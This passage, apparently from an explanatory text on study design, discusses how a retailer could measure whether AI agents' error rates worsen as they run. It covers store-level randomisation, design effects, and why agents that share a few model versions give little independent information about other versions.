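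Customers are harder to copy than records, so **assignment by group** gives whole stores or regions the same treatment. The retailer might reset every agent in ten randomly chosen stores and none in another ten, so that most customers meet only one kind of agent. Varying the share of agents reset in each store, from none to half to all, can also show whether agents affect one another. If they don't, agents that keep their notes should do equally well in every store. If those agents do better where the retailer has reset their neighbors, the neighbors' notes were harming them too.

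This protection makes the study less precise, because results from the same store tend to be alike. Suppose 20 stores each supply 1,000 conversations, and the correlation between conversations in the same store is only 0.01. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11, so the 20,000 conversations provide as much information as roughly 1,800 independent ones. Adding stores would improve precision far more than adding conversations per store. The stores also have to be reasonably separate, since shared customers or a shared help file can spread the influence from one store to another.

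### When thousands of agents share three models

A company may run thousands of agents on only three models. Agents on the same model share its weights, and so share any tendency to write vague notes. A thousand of them therefore provide only one example of how agents that start on a given version change as they run.

Suppose the retailer starts 1,000 agents on each of three versions. After six months, running time has added 2 points to the error rate on the first version, 5 on the second and 11 on the third, an average of 6. If an analyst treats the 3,000 agents as independent and their individual effects have a standard deviation of about 10 points, the 95% interval for the average runs from 5.6 to 6.4. The estimate looks very precise, but the interval doesn't contain the effect for any of the three versions.

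For a claim about versions in general, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_v^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{Vm}}$$

where $V$ is the number of versions, $m$ is the number of agents on each, and $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_a$ are the standard deviations between versions and between agents on the same version. Adding agents shrinks only the second term, which is already tiny here. The first depends on the three figures 2, 5 and 11, whose standard deviation is 4.6. The next table shows the resulting 95% intervals, and what they would be if the retailer had tested more versions with the same average and spread.

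| Versions tested | Average effect across versions | Effect for one further version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −5 to 17 points | −17 to 29 points |
| 10 | 3 to 9 points | −5 to 17 points |
| 30 | 4 to 8 points | −4 to 16 points |

With three versions, the retailer can't tell whether running time harms agents on average across versions. Ten versions would answer that question, but the next version could still hold up or deteriorate as it runs. Testing 30 would hardly narrow the prediction for that version, because the versions do differ in how running time affects them.

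Even these intervals may be too narrow for claims about future models. They are calculated as if the next version were a random draw from the same population, but developers change their methods and try to fix known weaknesses. Versions from one developer also tend to resemble each other, so ten of them may provide less information than ten from different developers.

A simple check is to leave out one version at a time. Without the third version the average falls from 6 points to 3.5, and without the first it rises to 8. If a conclusion changes this much, the analyst should report each version separately. The Moltbook study's intervals account for repeated observations of the same agent but not for similarities between agents that share a model. Its agents ran on various models that changed over time, so the intervals may be too narrow for claims about agents on other models.

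The number of versions matters less if the retailer only wants to choose among these three. It then needs to know only each version's own effect, which it can estimate precisely from its thousands of agents.

A study that makes broader claims should spread its agents over more versions. With the same standard deviations, 600 agents on three versions give a standard error of about 2.7 points, while 50 agents on each of 12 versions give 1.4. Including older models with downloadable weights is a practical way to add versions, although they may age differently from current ones. Before adopting a new model, the retailer can also replay six months of claims through it. The retailer would learn more about that model from this test than from running another thousand agents on the old ones.
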